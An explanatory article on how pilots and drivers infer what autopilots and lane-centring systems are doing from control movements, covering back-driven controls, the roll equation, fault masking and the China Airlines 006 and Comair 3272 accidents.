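# Inferring Automation State from Control Movements: What Operators Read in Control Columns, Thrust Levers and Steering Wheels, and Where the Reading Misleads

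## How automation moves a control, and which controls stay still

Inferring automation state from control movements means working out what an automatic system is doing by watching or feeling the control it moves. An aircraft's autopilot, which holds the aircraft on a path the pilot has selected, may turn the same wheel the pilot would turn. A lane-centring system, which keeps a car in the middle of its lane, may turn the steering wheel under the driver's hands. The pilot or driver may conclude from the movement that the system is on, or that a crosswind is pushing the vehicle sideways.

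Here, a control is any device that a person holds or moves to steer or set power, such as a control column, thrust lever or steering wheel. Engineers call it an inceptor. A person looking at a control sees only its position, which is easy to confuse with the automation's command or the vehicle's response. For example, an autopilot can command 20 degrees of bank while the pilot's wheel is 15 degrees off centre and the aircraft has banked only 12 degrees.

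Whether the control moves at all depends on how the builder connected it.

### From the autopilot to the control wheel

Hinged panels on the wings, called ailerons, roll an aeroplane by deflecting in opposite directions. Elevators on the tail pitch the nose up or down, and the rudder swings it left or right. In a mechanically controlled aircraft, steel cables connect these surfaces to the cockpit, where the pilot pushes or pulls a control column for pitch and turns a control wheel mounted on the column for roll.

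The FAA (2022), the US aviation regulator, treats the autopilot as a device for correcting errors in its handbook for aircraft mechanics. If a gust tips a level aircraft to the left, a gyroscope senses the tilt and produces an electrical signal. The autopilot computer amplifies the signal and sends it to the aileron servo, which in the simplest case is a reversible electric motor with reduction gears. The motor turns a drum that pulls a short bridle cable, which pulls the main control cable. The ailerons deflect and the aircraft starts to roll back.

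The main cable connects the ailerons to the pilot's wheel, so when the servo pulls on the cable, the wheel turns too. Nobody had to design the wheel's movement as a display, because it results from a connection that was already there.

The servo also needs a way to stop. As the ailerons move, a follow-up signal builds up against the gyroscope's signal, and when the two are equal the motor halts. If *e* is the bank error, *δ* the aileron deflection, and *a* and *b* the strengths of the two signals per degree, the motor halts when *a·e* = *b·δ*, which gives

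*δ* = (*a*/*b*) · *e*

With a ratio of one half, a 10-degree tilt brings 5 degrees of aileron. As the wings come level the error shrinks, and the follow-up signal drives the ailerons back to neutral. Someone watching the wheel sees it go out, pause and return. (This is the textbook analogue autopilot. Most large aircraft have rate-based ones, which counter how fast the aircraft is departing from its attitude, and the tidy proportion does not carry over to them.)

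On an airliner, cables carry the signal and hydraulics supply the force. Boeing's *737 Flight Crew Operations Manual* (2007) describes a wheel, column and pedals that connect mechanically to hydraulic power control units, which move the surfaces. In aircraft of this kind, the autopilot's servos are electro-hydraulic valves instead of electric motors. Moog's *Flight Controls Provider for the Boeing 737 MAX* (2019), a manufacturer's parts list, shows four autopilot actuators on the newest version of the 737. They work through the same linkage as the pilots, so the wheel and column still move. The MAX also uses some electronic control, however. According to Boeing's *737 MAX Flight Crew Operations Manual*, the wheel drives the ailerons through a mechanical quadrant, while electronic sensors on the wheel provide the input for the spoilers, the panels on top of the wing that help with roll.

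With hydraulic power, air pressing on the 737's elevator no longer pushes back on the pilot's hands, so a feel computer uses airspeed and tail position to set an artificial resistance at the column. *Stick and Feel System Design* (Gibson and Hess, 1997) traces artificial feel to the powered controls that designers turned to from the 1940s, as aircraft grew larger and faster.

A cockpit control can stay still even when it is mechanically linked to the surface that automation is moving. A designer can place a servo in series with the linkage, where it adds motion at the surface without moving the control. The 737's yaw damper works this way, making small rudder corrections against side-to-side oscillation while the pedals stay still.

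### The trim wheel and the thrust levers

Trim is the setting that lets an aircraft hold its pitch without steady pressure on the column. On the 737, an electric motor sets the trim by tilting the whole horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Cables connect the stabiliser to two large wheels on the console between the pilots, one beside each pilot's knee. These wheels turn whenever the electric trim runs, and a pilot can stop the stabiliser by grasping one of them.

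Several systems can start that motor, and the trim wheels turn whichever one does. The pilots have thumb switches, and the autopilot has its own trim circuit. Boeing also fits a speed trim system, which operates only when the autopilot is off and moves the stabiliser to bring the aircraft back towards its trimmed speed.

An indicator beside each wheel shows the stabiliser's position in units. The autopilot can trim between 0.05 and 14.5 units, while a pilot cranking the wheel by hand can reach 16.9. When the indicator is at 12, the autopilot can move the stabiliser another 2.5 units before reaching its upper limit. This remaining range is its control authority in that direction.

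Thrust has a separate automatic system, the autothrottle, which Airbus calls autothrust. It sets engine power to hold a chosen speed or deliver a chosen thrust. *An extra set of hands*, an article from the American pilots' association AOPA, describes a typical takeoff in which the pilot arms the system and pushes the levers forward. At a preset lever angle, a mechanism inside the throttle quadrant takes over and sets the final power. On the 737-800 each lever has its own servo motor, and a fault record published by the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, AAIB (2024), identifies the one for the No 1 engine's lever.

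On the 737, the servo motor moves the thrust lever, sensors send the lever's angle to the engine's electronic controller, and the controller adjusts the fuel. The command to the engine therefore passes through the lever, whereas the control wheel only shares a cable with the ailerons. Thrust responds to the lever after a delay, and airspeed responds to thrust after a longer one.

On most Boeings, the autothrottle moves the thrust levers as power varies. On an Airbus with autothrust engaged, the levers stay where the pilot put them while the engines speed up and slow down, a design that pilots still argue about.

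### The steering motor in a car

An ordinary modern car has an electric motor that helps the driver steer. It sits on the steering column or on the rack, the toothed bar that turns the front wheels. When a person is driving, a sensor measures how hard they twist the steering wheel, and the motor adds to their effort.

Lane centring uses the same motor. A camera finds the lane markings, a computer works out the steering needed to keep the car between them, and the motor applies the torque. The rack slides and turns the road wheels. The steering wheel turns too because the column is still geared to the rack, much as the pilot's wheel turns in an aircraft with cables. A driver holding the wheel feels the motor's push directly and can push back.

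### When wires replaced the link

Electronic signalling removed the reason for this movement. *Boeing B-777* (Bartley, 2001), a chapter by a Boeing engineer, explains the company's first fly-by-wire airliner, in which electrical signals replace most of the cables. Sensors measure how far the pilot has moved the column, and computers turn the measurement into commands for the hydraulic actuators at the surfaces. The autopilot's computers send their own commands to the same flight computers over a data connection, and nothing along that path pulls on the column. Left to itself, the column would stay centred while the autopilot flew a steep turn.

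In conventional aircraft, the cables moved the cockpit controls as a side effect while the autopilot flew. Boeing chose to keep this movement in the 777 by adding "backdrive actuators", motors that move the controls while the autopilot is flying. A control that the automation physically moves in step with its commands is called a back-driven control. Boeing had to specify, pay for and maintain this equipment. Bartley gives two reasons for the feature: pilots were used to the movement from conventional aircraft, and it lets them monitor the autopilot at a glance.

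Airbus went the other way with the A320. Its pilots each have a sidestick, a small stick beside the seat, which springs return to centre. As Qi, Whidborne and Lu (2026), in *A review of active inceptor systems technology*, describe it, the two sticks move independently of each other and do not reflect what the autopilot does. This is a passive control. It is lighter and simpler than a column, and in 1997 Gibson and Hess were already noting how far fly-by-wire had simplified sticks in general, with the complexity moving into the flight computers. They did not think the simplicity was desirable in every case. (The A320 does keep a pair of pitch trim wheels with a mechanical path to the tail, and those turn when the automatic trim runs.)

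An active control has software-controlled motors that reproduce movement and force. Gulfstream's G500 and G600 business jets, first certified in 2018, were the first civil aircraft to have active sidesticks. According to Qi and colleagues, the sticks move when the autopilot adjusts the controls, so they are back-driven as well as active. An active stick need not be back-driven, because the same motors with different software could vary the stick's stiffness without ever following the autopilot.

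AIN's *Active Sidesticks Pave Gulfstream Flight Control Path* (2016) describes the older G650 as fully fly-by-wire but with a mechanical connection between its two control yokes. This connection shows each pilot what the other is doing, but it doesn't show what the autopilot is doing unless an actuator moves the yokes.

Carmakers now face the same choice. Vehicle Dynamics International's *Steer-by-wire has become a reality at Mercedes-Benz* (2026) reports that buyers of the updated EQS saloon can choose steering with no mechanical link to the front axle. Two independent signal paths carry the driver's input, and the car calculates the road feel that a steering column would otherwise transmit. Autocar's *Driven* notes that Tesla and Toyota removed the linkage earlier. The Mercedes wheel goes from full left to full right in 170 degrees, compared with two or three complete turns in a conventional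 car, so the scale on which a driver reads the wheel's position is now a design decision. A manufacturer could also program the wheel to follow the road wheels or to hold still when the car steers itself.

| Vehicle | Connection from the control | When the automation acts |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 | Cables and linkages to hydraulic units | Wheel and column move, as do the trim wheels and thrust levers |
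| Airbus A320 | Electrical, passive sidestick | Sidestick and thrust levers stay still |
| Gulfstream G500 and G600 | Electrical, active sidestick | Sidestick moves with the autopilot |
| Ordinary car with lane centring | Steering column geared to the rack | Steering wheel turns |
| Steer-by-wire car, such as the Mercedes EQS option | Electrical, with calculated road feel | Depends on the manufacturer's software |

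### Position, movement and force

A moving control gives an operator three cues, which are its position, its movement and the force it applies to the hand. The operator can read the position for as long as the control stays there. Movement can draw the attention of an operator who is looking elsewhere, but only while the control is moving. The operator can feel the force only while touching the control.

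Controls differ in how much their position and movement show. The 737's trim wheel makes many turns across its range, so its angle alone doesn't show the trim setting. The pilot notices the rotation and reads the position from the indicator next to the wheel. The F-16 fighter's sidestick responds mainly to force and, Qi and colleagues report, travels about 6.4 millimetres at most, so an onlooker would see almost no movement however hard the pilot pulled.

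Position and force are related, and engineers describe the relation by plotting one against the other. For a simple stick, leaving out the small initial force that it takes to start it moving,

*F* = *k* · (*x* − *x₀*)

where *F* is the force the hand must apply, *x* is the stick's position, *x₀* is the neutral position it returns to, and *k* is its stiffness. In a passive stick, springs fix both *k* and *x₀*. In an active stick, software can change either one while the aircraft flies.

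An autopilot can back-drive such a stick by shifting its neutral point, *x₀*. Suppose the stiffness is 2 newtons per degree and the autopilot moves the neutral point 5 degrees to the right. If no one is holding the stick, it travels 5 degrees, and the pilot can see it move. If the pilot holds it firmly at the old centre, it stays there, and the pilot feels a force of 10 newtons, about the weight of a litre of water. The same command is therefore seen as movement in the first case and felt as force in the second. This can also be done without software. The 737's Mach trim repositions the column's feel and centring unit at high speed, which changes where the column comes to rest.

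### Modes and the mode annunciator

A mode is the rule the automation is currently following, such as holding a heading or an altitude, and it can change during flight. Pilots select most modes on a panel, but some changes happen automatically when the aircraft meets a condition that the crew set up earlier.

The mode annunciator displays the names of the automation's modes. *Flight Mode Annunciator (FMA)* (2024), an entry in the aviation safety encyclopedia SKYbrary, places it across the top of the main flight display, with separate indications for lateral, vertical and thrust modes. The annunciator distinguishes an active mode from an armed one, which will become active when its conditions are met. An aircraft flying a fixed heading towards a runway's radio beam might show HDG (heading) as active and LOC (localizer, the beam that marks the runway's centreline) as armed. When the aircraft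 intercepts the beam, LOC becomes active. Colours vary between manufacturers, but Garmin's *AFCS Status Box* (2026) describes a common scheme in which armed modes are white and active modes are green.

The active mode determines which control the automation uses to hold speed. In a descent at idle power, the autothrottle closes the thrust levers and the autopilot holds the speed by raising or lowering the nose. SKYbrary labels this SPDE, "speed on elevator". In a descent at a fixed vertical speed, the autopilot uses pitch to hold the rate of descent, so the autothrottle holds the speed by adjusting thrust, which is labelled SPDT, "speed on thrust". On an aircraft whose automation moves all the controls, the levers would stay still during the idle descent and move back and forth during the fixed-rate descent, even with the same target speed.

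The annunciator also has a limit, because it shows the rule but not whether the aircraft is following it. FAA's *Automated Flight Control*, a handbook chapter for pilots, therefore tells pilots to check the annunciator after engaging a function and then check that the aircraft is following the desired track. None of the chapter's six steps is to watch the control wheel.

According to the chapter, it can also be unclear whether the pilot or the autopilot is flying. Many aircraft have a flight director, which computes the same guidance as an autopilot and displays it as bars for the pilot to follow, but has no servos to move the controls. Its modes can be active and its bars can indicate a left turn while the autopilot is off. In that case, the wheel and ailerons don't move unless the pilot turns the wheel.

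## What a control's position shows and what it leaves open

A pilot flying in cloud has set the autopilot to turn right onto a new heading. The pilot glances at the control wheel, sees it turned to the right, and concludes that the aircraft is turning right as instructed. This is usually correct, but it depends on four premises:

1. The control moved.
2. The automation moved it.
3. The automation did so to pursue the goal the pilot gave it.
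4. The vehicle responded as the movement suggests.

Any one of these can be wrong even if the others are right. The pilot may have seen only the control's position and assumed that it had moved. A wheel 10 degrees right of centre may have been there for five minutes, in which case the turn the pilot has just selected did not put it there.

The two control wheels on a 737 are linked, so the captain sees the same movement whether the autopilot's servo or the first officer turns them. Even more things can move the trim wheels. On the 737 MAX, these include MCAS, the automatic trim function involved in two fatal crashes.

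The autopilot may also be following the wrong target. Suppose the pilot selected a heading to the right but never engaged heading mode, and the autopilot is still following a stored route that also bends right here. The wheel turns right and the aircraft banks right, as the pilot expects, and the error doesn't show until the aircraft levels its wings on the wrong heading.

Suppose the left engine loses power and the aircraft starts to roll left. The autopilot turns the wheel right to hold the heading the pilot selected, but the aircraft doesn't turn right. Control input that cancels a disturbance, and so produces little or no visible motion, is called compensation.

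### The roll equation

A single equation shows how a turned wheel can go with level wings. Virginia Tech's *Aircraft Dynamics*, a set of course notes, simplifies the problem by imagining the aircraft pinned along its length, so that it can roll but do nothing else. With a term added for the disturbance, the equation is

*dp/dt* = −*a·p* + *b·δ* + *d*

Here *p* is the roll rate in degrees per second, positive to the right, and *dp/dt* is how quickly it changes. The angle of the control wheel is *δ*, also positive to the right, and *b* is the rolling acceleration that each degree of wheel produces. The disturbance *d* is the rolling acceleration that something else produces, such as a failed engine or ice on one wing. The damping *a* measures how strongly the air resists the roll.

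Damping is the reason a turned wheel doesn't make an aircraft roll faster and faster. As Flying's *There’s Something Essential in the Bank* explains, rolling reduces the angle at which the rising wing meets the air and increases it on the descending wing. The descending wing therefore gains lift, which opposes the roll. The same applies when a disturbance starts the roll: lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) describe the roll rate building up until damping balances the disturbance. At that point *dp/dt* is zero and the roll rate is

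*p* = (*b·δ* + *d*) / *a*

If the aircraft isn't rolling at all, *p* is zero as well, which leaves

*δ* = −*d* / *b*

A steady wheel angle with no roll therefore measures the disturbance, not the motion.

In an invented example, *a* is 1 per second, *b* is 1, and *d* is −15, a push to the left. The aircraft would roll left at 15 degrees per second with the wheel centred, but it wouldn't roll with the wheel 15 degrees right.

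If the disturbance grows to −18 while the wheel stays at 15 degrees, the roll rate settles at 15 − 18 = −3, so the aircraft rolls left at 3 degrees per second with the wheel still turned right. According to Virginia Tech, the roll reaches 98 per cent of its final rate in four time constants, which is four seconds here because the time constant, 1/*a*, is one second. After ten seconds the aircraft has banked 27 degrees to the left.

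The invented damping is realistic. In Holleman's *Flight Investigation of the Roll Requirements for Transport Airplanes in Cruising Flight* (1970), five test pilots rated different roll responses in a modified Lockheed JetStar. They wanted a time constant of 1.8 seconds or less, and the JetStar's own was about 0.8 seconds. The value of *b* is high, however. The pilots were satisfied with a maximum roll rate of about 20 degrees per second from about 60 degrees of wheel, or a third of a degree per second for each degree of wheel. On an aircraft with that response, the same disturbance would need 45 degrees of wheel instead of 15.

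The value of *b* also changes during a flight, because the force from the ailerons is roughly proportional to the square of airspeed. If the invented aircraft slows to 80 per cent of its original speed, *b* drops to 0.64 and the wheel must turn from 15 degrees to about 23 to cancel the same disturbance. If the wheel creeps further to the right, the disturbance may be growing or the aircraft may be slowing down.

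### Working backwards to the disturbance

Engineers have a standard way of making this inference in software. Sariyildiz, Oboe and Ohnishi (2019), in *Disturbance Observer-based Robust Control and Its Applications*, review the disturbance observer, which Ohnishi proposed for servo motors in 1983. The observer starts from the control input and a model of the machine, compares the motion they predict with the measured motion, and treats the difference as a disturbance. For the rolling aircraft, this means rearranging the equation:

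*d* = *dp/dt* + *a·p* − *b·δ*

The wheel angle supplies only the last term. A pilot who looks at nothing else is assuming that the other two are zero.

Even with all three terms, the estimate doesn't identify a cause. Sariyildiz and colleagues describe how the estimate combines model errors with outside forces. Suppose damage to an aileron halves *b* from 1 to 0.5. The pilot turns the wheel 20 degrees right and the aircraft rolls right at 10 degrees per second. An observer still using the old value predicts 20, so it estimates a disturbance of −10, although nothing is pushing the aircraft left.

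The autopilot doesn't need to identify the cause either. Kennaway (2015) points out in *When causation does not imply correlation* that a feedback controller senses only the quantity it controls and its target value. An autopilot holding the wings level can correct for a failed engine without any signal from the engine.

Kennaway also simulated a simple control loop with a fixed goal. The controller's output had an almost perfect negative correlation with the disturbance (−0.999) but almost no correlation with the controlled quantity (0.002). So if an autopilot is only holding the wings level, a pilot can infer the disturbance very accurately from its wheel movements but almost nothing about the bank angle.

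But when the goal also varied, independently of the disturbance and by the same amount, the output correlated about 0.72 with the goal and −0.72 with the disturbance. Someone guessing the direction of the disturbance from the output would then be right about three times in four, compared with one in two by chance. A pilot is in this situation when they see the wheel turn right and don't know whether the autopilot is starting a turn or cancelling a roll.

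Even an observer who knows most of the disturbances may be unable to infer the controlled quantity from the controller's output. In another run, Kennaway let the observer measure disturbances that made up 90 per cent of the variation. The sum of these and the output had a correlation of only 0.13 with the controlled quantity, because the controller held that quantity so steady that its remaining variation was small compared with the unmeasured disturbances. Pilots need an instrument that shows bank directly, because they can't work it out from the wheel and a list of known faults.

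These patterns hold only when the controller is fast enough to keep up. When Kennaway made the goal and the disturbance vary ten times faster than the controller could respond, the output correlated with neither. The wheel's position can therefore reflect a slowly failing engine much better than a burst of sharp gusts.

### A held wheel in an aircraft and in a car

In an aircraft, the wheel sets how fast the bank changes, and the bank makes the aircraft turn. For a steady turn, a pilot rolls into the bank and then returns the wheel to near neutral. Flight Training (2023), a magazine for student pilots, contrasts this with a car, where the driver keeps the wheel turned.

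If nothing disturbs the invented aircraft, holding the wheel 10 degrees right for two and a half seconds and then centring it leaves the aircraft in a 25-degree bank. At 250 knots, a 90-degree turn at that bank takes about three-quarters of a minute. The wheel is off centre for only about five seconds of the turn, half of that time to the left as the aircraft rolls level.

If the pilot held the wheel 15 degrees right for ten seconds, the aircraft would roll to 135 degrees, well past vertical. So if the wheel has been there for ten seconds and the aircraft is still upright, something must be countering the roll.

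Small deflections are harder to interpret. According to the FAA's *Airplane Flying Handbook*, most aeroplanes tend to level themselves in banks of up to about 20 degrees, so the pilot keeps slight pressure towards the turn. Between 20 and 45 degrees, the ailerons can stay neutral. In steeper banks, the outer wing travels faster and produces more lift, so the pilot has to apply aileron *against* the turn to stop the bank from increasing. A wheel held left of centre in a steep right turn can therefore be normal.

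The angle of a car's steering wheel roughly determines how sharply the car turns. *Fair and Safe* (2025), a paper on automated driving at intersections, gives the low-speed rule that the angle of the front wheels, in radians, equals the wheelbase divided by the radius of the car's path. By this rule, a car with a wheelbase of 2.8 metres on a bend with a radius of 280 metres must have its front wheels turned 0.01 radians, a little over half a degree. If the steering wheel turns 15 degrees for each degree at the front wheels, the driver holds it about 9 degrees off centre.

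*Course-Referenced Lateral Control of Trail-Following Convoys* (2026) derives a single steering angle that keeps a vehicle on an arc of constant curvature. At higher speeds the tyres slip sideways, and the angle needs a correction that grows with the square of the speed, but the corrected angle stays constant if the speed and curvature do. The driver holds that angle for the whole bend, whereas a pilot who held the control wheel over for a whole turn would roll the aircraft upside down.

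The car's rule fails in a crosswind, as the aircraft's does after an engine failure. A wind from the left pushes the car to the right, so the driver or the lane-centring system holds the steering wheel slightly left to go straight. In the example car, 3 degrees of left steering would normally indicate a left-hand bend with a radius of about 800 metres, but in this wind the same angle indicates a straight road.

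*Effects of Crosswinds on Vehicle Response*, a 1980 report of full-scale tests, found that a simple formula could predict the steady rate at which a steady wind turned a vehicle. Ordinary cars had little trouble, but a Volkswagen Microbus and cars towing trailers were more sensitive. The driver has to steer against this turning. If a driver is steering left to do so and the car passes behind a lorry that blocks the wind, the correction is suddenly unnecessary and the car swings left until the driver straightens the wheel.

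Few drivers mistake the crosswind correction for steering through a bend, because they can see that the road and the car are both going straight. A pilot in cloud cannot see outside and must read the aircraft's response from the instruments.

*Robust Offset-Free Lane-Keeping Control Framework for Vision-Only Automated Vehicles* (2026) describes a car controller whose basic model leaves out road curvature. An estimated disturbance term compensates for the omission and keeps the car in the middle of its lane. A steady crosswind would show up in the same term, so someone reading only that number couldn't tell the wind from a bend.

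### What an alarm does to the odds

Pilots rarely have to rely on the control's position alone to tell a turn from compensation. They also know which is more common, and they may hear an alarm. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, combines that knowledge with the evidence from the alarm.

In a hypothetical 1,000 cases, a pilot sees the autopilot holding the wheel to the right. In 990 of them the aircraft is entering an ordinary right turn, and in the other 10 the autopilot is compensating for a push to the left. A pilot who always assumes a turn is right 99 per cent of the time.

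An alarm sounds if the bank becomes too steep. Suppose it sounds in 1 of the 990 turn entries and in 8 of the 10 compensation cases. It sounds in those 8 because the autopilot can no longer hold the wings level.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn entry | 1 | 989 | 990 |
| Compensation | 8 | 2 | 10 |

Out of nine alarms, eight come from compensation. Before the alarm, a turn was 99 times as likely as compensation. After it, compensation is 8 times as likely as a turn, although the wheel is in the same position. In the form of Bayes' rule that uses odds,

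(10/990) × (0.8 ÷ 1/990) = 8

where the first bracket is the odds of compensation before the alarm, and the second is how much more often the alarm sounds in compensation than in a turn.

The result depends heavily on how rare compensation is. If compensation occurred in only 1 moment in 10,000 and the alarm rates stayed the same, a turn would still be about 13 times as likely as compensation after the alarm. A pilot can't tell which is happening by calculating odds in the cockpit, but the attitude indicator immediately shows the direction of the bank.

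The direction matters because the two explanations call for opposite actions. If the aircraft has banked too far right, the pilot should turn the wheel left. In the earlier example, the aircraft was rolling left at 3 degrees per second with the wheel 15 degrees right. If the pilot moves the wheel to 15 degrees left, the aircraft rolls left at 33 degrees per second (−15 − 18 = −33). The pilot flying Sriwijaya Air flight 182 made a left input of this kind in 2021.

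### How fast the control is moving and how far it can still go

The alarm in this example comes only when the aircraft is already banking steeply, but the movement of the wheel can give earlier evidence. While the autopilot keeps the wings level, *δ* = −*d*/*b* at every moment, so if airspeed is constant, the speed at which the wheel turns measures how quickly the disturbance is growing.

The remaining control authority shows how much more disturbance the autopilot can cancel. Suppose the autopilot can turn the wheel no further than 25 degrees, and the wheel is now at 15. If it is steady, the autopilot may be able to hold the wings level for the rest of the flight. If it is moving right at half a degree per second, the autopilot will reach its limit in

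(25 − 15) / 0.5 = 20 seconds.

If the disturbance then grows to −30, the aircraft rolls left at 5 degrees per second with the wheel as far right as the autopilot can put it.

*Pilot Detection of Masked Hazards and Failures in Manual and Automated Flight* (van den Eijkel, 2023) describes an engine failure simulated at Delft University of Technology. The autopilot moved the control from centre to 30 degrees right in 60 seconds, and if the pilot did nothing, the aircraft entered a spin at 72 seconds.

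Half a degree per second is one-twelfth the speed of a clock's second hand, so a pilot is unlikely to notice the movement in a single glance. If the pilot compares two glances ten seconds apart, judging the wheel's angle to within 3 degrees each time, the estimated speed can be wrong by up to 0.6 degrees per second, which is more than the true speed. Waiting a minute between glances reduces the possible error to 0.1 degrees per second, but in the Delft scenario this would leave only 12 seconds before the spin.

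The same trade-off applies to software. Sariyildiz and colleagues note that a software observer can estimate how fast a disturbance is changing as well as how large it is, but the more elaborate estimate is more sensitive to measurement noise.

The pilot also has to know where the limit is. The 737's trim indicator helps with this, but a control wheel at 15 degrees looks the same whether the autopilot's limit is 20 degrees or 60.

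### What the pilot expects to see

Whether a pilot notices any of this depends on what the pilot expected. Mumaw, Billman and Feary (2020), in *Analysis of Pilot Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness*, describe monitoring as sensemaking, a continuous effort to understand what is going on. They distinguish a pilot's mental models, or general knowledge of how things work, from the situation model, the pilot's understanding of what is happening now.

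In their account, pilots monitor in a cycle. A pilot notices a gap or something puzzling in the situation model, looks for evidence that would resolve it, and decides whether to act. The pilot then updates the model with the evidence and the results of any action, and the updated model shapes what the pilot looks for next. Much of this monitoring involves comparing an indication with an expected value, as when a pilot wonders why the airspeed hasn't fallen as much as it should have by now.

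A pilot who has the roll-rate rule in mind expects the control wheel to return to near neutral a few seconds after a turn begins. If it stays at 15 degrees, the pilot has a reason to ask what the autopilot is working against. A pilot who thinks of the control wheel as a steering wheel expects it to stay turned, so he or she sees the same position as confirmation of the turn and has no reason to question it.

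Mumaw and colleagues use a bank alert as an example of evidence contradicting what a pilot expected. The pilot is surprised and has to find out why the aircraft isn't in the expected state. The researchers use the term "re-framing" for recognising that the current situation differs from what the pilot believed it to be. In the invented example, re-framing means abandoning, within seconds, an explanation that had been right 99 times in 100. Stress makes this harder because it narrows attention to the cues that already seem central.

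The model describes skilled monitoring, and *A Model of Monitoring as Sensemaking* also proposes it as a basis for training. The model doesn't measure how often pilots read control positions correctly. The NASA report's list of eight kinds of monitoring, drawn largely from interviews with pilots, includes checking the effect of the pilot's own control inputs but has no separate entry for watching a control that the autopilot moves.

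Van den Eijkel uses the cycle to explain how the autopilot's compensation can interfere with the pilot's search for evidence. By cancelling the aircraft's movement, the autopilot can remove the cue that would have made the pilot question the situation, or leave the pilot to update the situation model with the wrong information. The pilot sees the expected level wings and steady heading, and has little reason to look down at the wheel.

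## Steady corrections as a sign of a hidden fault

Automation masks a fault when its corrections remove the vehicle motion that would have revealed the fault. This can happen even when the automation is working as designed. For example, the better an autopilot holds the wings level against a failing engine, the less the pilot can learn about the engine from the way the aircraft flies.

If the controls are back-driven, the wheel or column drifts slowly as the autopilot adds correction, which leaves one trace of the fault in the cockpit. A pilot who looks at the control or rests a hand on it may notice.

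The correction also explains why a masked fault can end so abruptly. The invented aircraft in the roll equation needed 15 degrees of right wheel to cancel a push to the left. If the autopilot disconnects and the wheel returns to centre, nothing opposes the push. Starting from level wings, the bank angle *φ* after *t* seconds is

*φ* = (*d*/*a*) · [*t* − (1 − *e*^(−*at*))/*a*]

With *d* at −15 and *a* at 1, the aircraft has banked 31 degrees to the left after three seconds. The fault may have grown over minutes, but a pilot who takes three seconds to react must correct for all of it with the aircraft already in a steep bank.

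### China Airlines flight 006

On 19 February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747SP was cruising at 41,000 feet over the Pacific when its No. 4 engine, the outer one on the right wing, lost power. The thrust from the other engines then pushed the aircraft to the right. The autopilot corrected to the left while the crew tried to restart the engine and the airspeed slowly fell.

The captain then disengaged the autopilot. Van den Eijkel recounts that the aircraft rolled right onto its back and fell 30,000 feet before the crew regained control. The dive put more than 5 g on the airframe, and the aircraft landed at San Francisco missing its landing gear doors and part of its horizontal stabiliser.

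The crew had known about the engine problem from the start, but the autopilot's correction hid how close the aircraft was to going out of control. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that the autopilot had "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control. It also blamed fatigue and the crew's over-reliance on the autopilot.

The cognitive scientist Donald Norman discussed cases like this in *The 'problem' with automation* (1990). He imagined a captain who hands the aircraft to a human copilot instead of an autopilot. As the fault grew, the copilot would probably say, "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more." Norman concluded that the problem was how little feedback the automation gave, not how much of the flying it did.

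The captain would hear the copilot's remark without having to look at the wheel. The remark would also describe a trend, whereas one glance at the wheel shows only its position. But this argument assumes that a person who is correcting more and more notices doing so. The NTSB based a recommendation on a similar assumption after an accident in 1997.

### Comair flight 3272

On 9 January 1997, an Embraer EMB-120, a twin-engine turboprop, was approaching Detroit in cloud with 29 people on board and the autopilot engaged. According to the NTSB's *In-Flight Icing Encounter and Uncontrolled Collision With Terrain* (1998), the aircraft probably gathered a thin layer of rough ice as it descended from 7,000 to 4,000 feet. Tests in an icing tunnel later produced a coating like sandpaper, no more than a quarter of an inch thick and partly translucent. The pilots may not have been able to see the ice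 on their aircraft.

The ice began to affect the aircraft's performance about five minutes before the crash. During those minutes, air traffic controllers had the crew descend, turn and slow down several times. Each instruction gave the autopilot an ordinary reason to move the controls. Norman's copilot would have found a growing correction easier to notice in steady flight.

The crew were slowing to an assigned 150 knots when, at 15:53:59, a controller told them to turn left onto an easterly heading. The aircraft began to bank left, and at 15:54:10 it passed 20 degrees. The autopilot normally stopped the roll at about 25 degrees in this mode, but the aircraft was rolling faster than it should have been, so the autopilot began turning the wheel to the right. The aircraft kept rolling left, and NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1998), a letter to NASA about the accident, describes the wheel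 and the bank moving in opposite directions for the next 14 seconds.

In the first six of those seconds, the wheel moved no more than 10 degrees and the bank didn't pass 30. An ordinary turn looks much the same at this stage, because the autopilot brings the wheel back as the bank reaches its target. Here, abnormally, the wheel kept moving right while the bank kept increasing, and a pilot could recognise that only by comparing the wheel with the attitude indicator.

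The pilots were paying attention to the airspeed and had begun adding power. About three seconds before the autopilot disconnected, the captain pointed out the low-speed indication to the first officer. The autopilot then disconnected by itself when the bank passed its 45-degree limit, with the wheel about 18 degrees to the right.

Less than two seconds later the wheel was about 19 degrees to the *left*. The bank had increased from 45 degrees to about 140, which is nearly upside down, and the nose had dropped to 17 degrees below the horizon. The pilots reacted within a second but could not recover, and everyone on board died.

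The NTSB found that the autopilot had apparently worked normally throughout. If one of the pilots had kept a light grip on the wheel, they would have been more likely to notice it moving against the turn. They still could not have felt the growing force behind that movement, because the autopilot's servo was supplying it and a relaxed hand just travels with the wheel. If the pilots had been flying by hand, the NTSB concluded, they would likely have noticed that holding the left bank took more and more force to the right, and would have sped up or taken some other action to avoid losing control.

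Even a few seconds' warning could have helped. In simulator tests after the accident, pilots could prevent the loss of control through most of the roll, up to the moment the autopilot disconnected, by reducing the wing's angle to the airflow.

The NTSB also compared the accident with Westair flight 7233, another EMB-120 that had trouble in icing conditions. Its pilots felt the airframe shudder and disconnected the autopilot themselves, so they already had their hands on the wheel when the worst of the rolling began about four seconds later. They lost 600 feet and recovered. This comparison favours hand-flying, but the flights differed in other ways. The Westair crew reported turning on the de-icing boots, rubber strips that inflate to crack ice off the wings, and their aircraft had been below its target speed for three and a half minutes, compared with ten seconds for Comair's.

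In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB blamed the FAA for inadequate icing standards, for not ensuring that airlines used an approved de-icing procedure, and for not requiring adequate minimum speeds. It didn't mention masking. The ice and the low speed led to the roll, and the crew had little warning because of masking.

### The recommendation to fly by hand in ice

After the accident, the NTSB recommended that the FAA make turboprop airline pilots disconnect the autopilot whenever they switch on the anti-ice systems. Narrower bans already existed. After an ATR 72 crashed in icing conditions at Roselawn, Indiana, in 1994, the FAA barred pilots of ATR 42s and 72s from using the autopilot in such conditions unless the operator modified the aircraft or adopted other procedures and training. Comair's manuals prohibited using the autopilot in icing from unusually large droplets because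 it could mask changes in handling. The NTSB considered this kind of ban inadequate because crews may not recognise that ice is building up.

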